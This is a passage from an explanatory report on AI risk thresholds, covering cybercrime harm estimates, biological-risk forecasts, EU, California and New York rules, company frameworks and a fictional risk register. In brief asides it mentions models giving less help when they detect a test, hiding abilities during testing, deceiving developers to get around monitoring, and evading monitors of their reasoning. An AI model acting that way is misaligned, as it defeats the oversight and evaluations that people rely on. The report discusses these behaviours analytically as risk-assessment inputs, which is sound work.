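added harm = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this cost among ten routes, then estimates how many extra attacks people would make if they had public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It holds existing attacks constant, so they cancel out and only the extra ones remain. Four of the routes show how the numbers combine.

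| Route | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
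| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |

The ten routes add up to $67.9 billion a year. The 60 per cent success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

The researchers acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own judgements, and they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. Uncertainty about that total alone means the result could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

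Other assumptions could move it further. Suppose existing phishers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 10 to 12 per cent. That would add another

80 million × 0.02 × $10,000 = $16 billion

However, the calculation does not account for AI helping defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Estimates for the ransomware route also remain in conflict. Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each step of a break-in and get an 8.4 per cent chance of success, a seventh of the success rate in the simulated network.

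Most of the total does not depend on the ability that the test measures. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, and would remain even if the model had failed all ten attempts on the simulated network. A capability threshold based on that test would therefore track only about a quarter of the estimated harm.

The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to release the same model.

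| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through the service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The differences between these rows also come from judgement. Anterola and colleagues assume, for instance, that publishing the weights doubles the harm. They therefore rely most on a conclusion that doesn't need precise estimates: public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year even at the lowest starting figure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year at the central figure, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service gives them. An auditor could test whether the company's safeguards achieve that.

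Forecasters predict an effect of similar size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion (24 per cent more) if it was rapid. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, AI adds about 14 per cent to the baseline. The comparisons differ, because a world with slow progress still has AI in it, but an analyst could reasonably use them as a rough check on each other.

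Anterola and colleagues propose that every company add safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget, and they would keep this threshold even if the harm estimates changed. To guard against a lucky result, their rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. They use the dollar figure to explain why the ability matters and a test to decide when safeguards are due, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

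### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons and find that they cannot fill it in. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. An error in the figure for biological weapons could go uncorrected for decades, whereas insurance claims and breach reports will eventually reveal an error in the figure for ransomware.

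One way to estimate the probability of a successful attack is to divide the attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, assuming the earlier stages worked. Most existing tests measure planning and knowledge, and models already score close to the maximum on some of them. No widely accepted test covers all the stages. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 50 to 100 per cent, the chance of a complete attack doubles, but better planning cannot raise it any further. After that, the risk depends on whether AI helps with practical and physical work.

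The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model might also give less help when it detects a test.

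To set a usable threshold, experts would need to estimate AI's effect at each stage, giving ranges that a simulation could combine. Anterola and colleagues would trigger safeguards if the chance of success roughly doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, mainly because of AI's help with the practical stages. Nobody has collected these estimates yet.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

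Anterola and colleagues do not estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nothing like it has happened before and faster progress could worsen many other dangers at once. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a company would cross if AI made its models improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

This is meant to be a minimum that existing company policies already imply. OpenAI's threshold refers to fivefold speed for several months, and Anthropic's to doubled speed over a year. If "several months" means three, both produce the same amount of extra progress:

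(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 161, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

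Outsiders can check this rule with public data, which is an advantage over most company thresholds. But it misses slower accelerations that last longer. A company that tripled its pace for a year would make 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as either company's threshold implies, without crossing the proposed threshold. Like the companies' own speed thresholds, the rule also triggers late. Because it doesn't include a probability of harm, a company cannot use it to rank automated research against its other risks.

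### Bayesian networks

Analysts can also combine many small pieces of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that lead to it.

Their example is phishing. They cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and personalised, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Suppose AI personalises a fifth of all phishing messages. The chance that a recipient clicks is then

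0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 20 per cent

If the share of personalised messages rises to three-fifths, the chance becomes 37 per cent. Analysts can also use the network to infer a cause from its effect. In the first case, if someone has clicked, there is a 53 per cent chance that the message was personalised. Analysts can add variables for email filters, staff training and the price of criminal tools, and update any of them when new evidence arrives.

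This would fix one weakness in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, who treat their ten routes as separate even though a stolen password can be the first step in a ransomware attack. A network can include that link. It can also start from expert opinion and give data more weight as it accumulates.

The method requires estimating and maintaining many more probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies' reports, an important source of data, may exaggerate threats to increase sales. They also acknowledge that no suitable data exists for checking a network's output on intolerable AI risks. Their published network is illustrative and does not estimate the overall risk, so for now the method is a good way to organise evidence about cybercrime but does not provide the probability of a catastrophe.

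### What experts and forecasters expect

When no model can estimate a probability, a company can ask experts and forecasters to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

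| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were that developers kept their models' weights private and made safety training harder to get around, and that the law required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

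A company could enter these numbers directly in a risk register. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would cut expected deaths from 1,250 a year to 400. The comparison is also more reliable than the individual estimates. If the experts' estimates were all ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the yearly risk was then 1.5 per cent. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later put a similar question to a different group, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The second group contained more general forecasters, but the first survey had found similar views among forecasters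 and experts. The fivefold increase in the first survey seems to have been a poor guide to what people would think once the ability existed.

The 77 members of the second group disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the lower figure means five expected deaths a year, which would tie it with the dosage errors in entry A, the invented register entry. The higher figure means 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would make the outbreak 200 times as important. These estimates cover outbreaks from every human cause, so a company would still have to work out how much its own model contributed.

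Estimates for larger catastrophes vary as well. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 per cent, while AI experts put it at 12 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 0.38 and 3 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

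The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026 asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Catastrophe happens by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

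The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about this than they had about catastrophe in 2022, perhaps because smaller accidents and attacks provide more evidence.

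A median can also hide a lot of uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, who set up the panel behind this survey, found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a company cannot remove by asking more experts.

### Why surveys can differ a hundredfold

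Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report far higher estimates. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting the experts see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further measures against AI risks. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance.

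Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI could cause $100 billion in losses over five years by increasing that cost by only 4 per cent. A register that listed this 21.5 per cent estimate next to the 1 per cent estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity would be comparing very different events.

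Estimates also depend on the method of averaging. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. It also reports a median answer of around 50 per cent to a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard.

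The 24 risks also overlap, so a company cannot add up their percentages. Help with a biological weapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The ranking of the risks is more useful to a company than the percentages, because the experts judged all 24 on the same scale.

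### Forecasts tested in a laboratory

Researchers can check forecasts of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, but nobody can check a forecast of the catastrophe itself in time to use it. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025.

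| Success at all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was small enough to be due to chance. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, though the groups were small.

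In the earlier survey, experts expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. In this one, they overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. A company therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the respondents answered the question about outbreaks again. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their answers also moved closer together, although agreement does not make them right. Before the results came out, the respondents who best predicted the trial had given a median of 0.18 per cent, not far from everyone else's. Their skill at predicting the trial therefore did little to settle the outbreak question, where researchers could not check the estimates.

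### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very low probability can be misleading even when the arithmetic behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

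Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total is

1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

That is 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

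The argument can change the order of a register. Staff put the chance of entry B, the invented attack that kills 100,000 people, at one in 100,000 a year. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their analysis is flawed, for example because a model hid an ability during testing, and that the true chance would then be one in 1,000. The total is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,200

Expected deaths rise from one a year to about 11, which puts entry B above the dosage errors.

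The argument's weak point is that it also relies on a guess at the probability that applies if the analysis is flawed. If that probability were one in a million, entry B's total would fall slightly. The argument is therefore strongest against extremely small estimates, where almost any plausible mistake would make the true figure larger. A company that wants to record one chance in a billion should need two arguments for that figure that do not share assumptions. The same reasoning supports the FAA's rule that staff cannot place a hazard in the lowest likelihood band based mainly on expert judgement.

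### Should these estimates guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers can count similar past events, but none resembles human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical laws, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they think turns a feeling into a number and gives it more authority than it deserves.

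Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can measure how good forecasters are at predicting such events. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly show whether the yearly chance was closer to 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, just as 24 safe Shuttle flights could not settle the dispute over the Shuttle's risk. People who are good at ordinary political forecasts may not be good at forecasting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and not to restrict AI development on the basis of these probability estimates.

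Koessler and colleagues answer that any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it says how much. A written estimate at least lets others challenge it. Forecasters can also show skill on related questions that resolve sooner, as the superforecasters did in the laboratory trial. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the faults of expert surveys, but suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may show who responds best to new evidence.

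Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about the absolute probability of an AI catastrophe. The laboratory trial supports them, since forecasters' accuracy there barely affected their estimates of an outbreak. Their objection is much weaker for cybercrime, where analysts can compare estimates with recorded losses, and for questions about how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. Their policy advice also has a drawback, because a government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible is, in practice, treating the risk as negligible.

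A poor estimate can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. If the yearly chance of such an outbreak is between 0.005 and 1 per cent, the safeguard would save between 2.5 and 500 expected lives a year. If it costs $10 million a year, each life saved costs between $20,000 and $4 million, and an organisation willing to pay $5 million per life should buy it whichever forecaster is right. If it costs $1 billion a year, each life saved costs between $2 million and $400 million. The decision then depends on which forecaster to believe, and the surveys cannot show who is right.

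## What AI laws and standards say about severity and likelihood

The main European and US rules for AI refer to both severity and likelihood, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies decide how much risk they will accept and may not proceed if a model exceeds that limit. California and New York set a minimum severity and deal with likelihood only through the words "foreseeable and material". Both approaches rely mainly on capability thresholds, which companies can apply without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

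### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. This definition fits probability-weighted ranking but does not require it, because a company can combine likelihood and severity without multiplying them.

Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties, which depend on a narrower term, "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. The required level of ability rises as the best models improve, so an older model can fall below it without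 becoming safer.

Under Article 55, these developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on accepting risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### How the Code defines acceptable risk

Developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they estimate the probability and severity of harm.

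The Code allows very rough estimates. A company can give a probability distribution, a matrix entry such as "unlikely" by "high", or a single word such as "moderate". Some forecasters put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.005 per cent and others at 1 per cent, and a company could call either figure "unlikely".

The developer must consider the estimate when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but does not have to build it into the criteria for that decision. It sets tiers for each risk and must define them by what a model can do. It may add risk estimates or measures of how a model tends to behave, but it can't define a tier by probability alone. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. A developer can use other criteria only for a risk outside the four, and only if tiers do not suit it.

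The Code leaves open how companies should combine a risk estimate with an ability when they define a tier, and their choice can make the tier stricter or weaker. Suppose a company's tier covers models that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. If the company adds "or the yearly chance of an attack exceeds one in 10,000", more models will reach the tier. If it uses "and" instead, a model with the ability stays below the tier unless staff estimate that the chance is that high. The tier then depends on the kind of guess about attackers that capability thresholds are meant to avoid.

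Developers must judge both each risk and the overall risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

They must also leave a safety margin that allows for models improving after the assessment, tests that miss abilities, and attackers who get around safeguards. The Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been, which few company policies mention.

Two parts of the Code come closer to severity-first escalation. One invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully, and the other counts harm that is hard to reverse as one sign of a systemic risk. Both affect which risks a developer identifies and studies, but neither makes a risk unacceptable regardless of its likelihood.

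### When a risk is not acceptable

A developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. If necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Code has no provision for a senior manager to approve an unacceptable risk, so it is stricter here than severity-first escalation and would not allow waivers like NASA's. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and loose enough criteria would have the same effect as a waiver.

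CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that developers cannot adjust their risk tolerance to suit a release because they must set the criteria in advance. The timetable weakens this protection. A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A company writing its first framework could therefore set the criteria after seeing most of its test results. It can also revise the criteria later if it records what changed and why.

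The stronger protection is that the developer must send a report to an outside body, the EU's AI Office, before release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer used, and what would invalidate that explanation.

The Code also prevents developers from approving a long series of models by comparing each one only with the last, which could let risk increase gradually. A developer can skip some steps for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model", but the earlier model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code came out.

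### California's severity floor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

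- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets an exact severity floor but does not define "foreseeable" or "material", the words that filter risks by likelihood. The invented attack in entry B kills 100,000 people, 2,000 times the floor, and has a yearly chance of one in 100,000. If "material" describes the probability alone, a company could argue that this risk is too remote to count. If it describes the importance of the risk as a whole, the number of deaths could make even that small chance material. The second reading suits a law about catastrophes better, because the first would exclude many of the events the law is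 about.

The floor also excludes harm that builds up from small incidents. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts damage from a single incident rather than a yearly total. In their calculation, phishing adds far more expected harm than attacks on critical infrastructure, but only an infrastructure attack does enough damage at once to exceed the floor.

Even an infrastructure attack may fall outside all three categories if a human hacker directs the model throughout, because expert-level help counts only for weapons.

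Under one exclusion, a developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A company therefore cannot use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they review the safeguards before deciding to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not prescribe safeguards or forbid a release, even when a risk counts as catastrophic.

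SB 53 sets a severity floor but leaves companies to write their own capability thresholds. A company could set a very high threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold honestly and did what it had promised.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This resembles escalation because information about severe risks goes outside the company. But the office does not have to approve or reject the risk, so nobody outside the company takes responsibility for accepting it.

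European incident reporting starts at a much lower severity. Under the Code, a developer must report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in causing a death. The dosage errors in entry A, which kill five people a year in separate incidents, would each be reportable in Europe but would never reach SB 53's floor of 50. An AI company could use a similar rule internally to alert senior managers to steady, small losses.

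### New York's amended act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed substantially before it was due to take effect. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor had agreed to sign it on the condition that legislators would then amend it.

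The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced that definition with California's, which includes the words "foreseeable and material". The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The change lowered the severity floor, so more events count, but it also weakened what developers must do. The original New York State Senate bill required safeguards to prevent "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act instead requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, as in California. Covering more events does little to protect the public if developers mainly have to describe what they already do.

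New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, these incidents include some that hurt no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

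A New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would bring back a limit on risk. Regulators would have until July 2028 to set minimum standards for company frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill does not define an unreasonable level, so regulators would have to decide how to weigh likelihood against severity.

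### How OpenAI applies the laws

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May as a single document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own policy on the most serious risks, so it now has two definitions of severe harm.

| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
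| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 people killed in one incident | $1 billion |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An attack that killed 300 people would be severe under the first two rows but not the third. A chemical release that killed ten people and blinded 200 would meet SB 53's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's governance framework, because OpenAI's figure leaves out injuries. The framework may still cover such a case, since it gives the figure as one example of severe harm. Staff who write only "catastrophic" in a risk register could mean any of these thresholds.

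Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the word for a different scale of harm, with examples including threats to human existence. Jackson and colleagues found that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for cyber offences, for which the scaling policy has no threshold.

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, three of the Code's four risks. Where practicable, it uses tiers that describe what a model can do or help someone do. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has therefore responded to the legal duty to estimate probability by using capability thresholds again, and the framework gives no figure for the chance of harm.

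OpenAI also considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it will not release the model without further safeguards. It does not publish the level of risk it considers too high. The EU Code allows this, but without a published level, outsiders can check only whether OpenAI followed its procedure.

The laws have led OpenAI to cover more dangers. The Preparedness Framework leaves deception and resistance to shutdown on a research list, but the governance framework has exploratory tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. It reaches the third tier when monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

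Manipulation is OpenAI's weak point under the Code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Code's list includes a similar danger. The governance framework describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it, and OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. The Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, including manipulation, so this approach falls short unless OpenAI has set them in the fuller framework that its public document summarises.

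### The NIST and ISO standards

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and recommends setting priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources, an approach close to probability-weighted ranking.

NIST makes an exception for unacceptable risk, where development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk well enough. Its three examples are when significant harm is imminent, when severe harm is already happening, and when "catastrophic risks are present".

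Read literally, the third example is stricter than severity-first escalation, because the presence of a catastrophic risk stops the work and no manager can approve continuing. It would also stop development of any model whose maker could not rule out a catastrophe. A more workable reading is that a catastrophic risk is "present" only when it is likely enough to be unacceptable, which makes the decision depend on probability again. NIST does not set a risk tolerance, so each organisation has to choose between these readings. A company that wants the exception to have any effect should define "present" in writing beforehand.

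ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, has no such exception. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether that effect is good or bad. Organisations usually describe a risk by its sources, possible events, consequences and likelihood. They compare the risk with criteria they set themselves, and may then decide to do nothing further. ISO 31000 warns that very uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several methods.

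The reference to objectives can be a problem for AI, because if a company's objectives are profit and growth, a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people matters only as far as it hurts the company. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, partly corrects this. Under it, organisations should assess effects on individuals and society separately from effects on the business. Neither standard sets a severity above which likelihood stops mattering, so a company could follow both and still rank entry B last.

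### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

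NIST lists imminent harm and catastrophic risk as separate reasons to stop, whereas the bill would require the government to prove both. Suppose officials found a 10 per cent chance that a model would cause 100,000 deaths sometime in the next ten years. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm was not imminent.

Aviation shows how such a test could fail. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of another before Boeing fixed the plane. A chance that low would hardly have proved that disaster was imminent, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

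A demanding test can be defended because blocking a product is a drastic step, and estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary so much that officials could find an expert to support almost any decision. But requiring imminence lets the company proceed while the risk is uncertain. The government could act only once the danger was close, and by then the developer might already have released the model's weights, which it couldn't recall.

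The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The promise did not cover what the government would have to prove in court.

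## One risk register under the three rules

The six entries below belong to a fictional AI company, and all the figures are made up. The letters do not carry over from earlier examples, so entry A is now wrong refund advice instead of dosage errors.

| Entry | Chance per year | Harm if it happens | Likelihood band | Severity band | Bands multiplied | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
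| A. Chatbot gives wrong refund advice | 0.9 | $2 million | 5 | 2 | 10 | $1.8 million |
| B. Customer data leaks | 0.2 | $50 million | 4 | 3 | 12 | $10 million |
| C. Hiring tool is biased | 0.1 | $30 million | 3 | 3 | 9 | $3 million |
| D. Model helps with a biological attack | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | 1 | 5 | 5 | $100 million |
| E. Thief uses a stolen model against infrastructure | 0.01 | $5 billion | 2 | 5 | 10 | $50 million |
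| F. Many interacting agents fail together | Blank | Over $1 billion | Blank | 5 | None | None |

The harm column includes deaths and injuries, converted to money, as well as damage. At $5 million per life, D's $1 trillion would be equivalent to 200,000 deaths. Likelihood band 1 covers chances of up to 0.1 per cent a year, band 2 up to 1 per cent, band 3 up to 10 per cent, band 4 up to 50 per cent, and band 5 anything higher. Severity band 1 covers harm below $1 million, band 2 up to $10 million, band 3 up to $100 million, band 4 up to $1 billion, and band 5 anything higher.

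Entry F concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. The company runs many of them at once, and staff can describe how one agent's mistake might spread through the others and cause more than $1 billion in damage. Staff cannot estimate the probability of this happening, and no test measures the risk.

### How the entries rank

Multiplying the bands puts B first with 12, then A and E with 10, C with 9 and D with 5. Expected harm puts D first, followed by E, B, C and A. D, the biological attack, moves from last to first because multiplied bands cap the score of any rare event. Adding the bands would barely help, because D's $1 trillion falls in the same top severity band as E's $5 billion, so D would score 6 and tie with C for last.

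F cannot be placed in either order. An ordinary spreadsheet would treat its empty probability cell as zero when multiplying, which is worse. F's expected harm would come out as $0, and a potential catastrophe would drop to the bottom of the list because nobody knew how likely it was.

D's first place is fragile. If staff put its probability at one in a million, its expected harm falls to $1 million a year and it drops below the refund advice. Suppose they are unsure, and spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in a hundred. Each tenfold step in that range is then equally likely to contain the true figure, and the mean is

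(0.01 − 0.000001) ÷ ln(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) ≈ 0.0011

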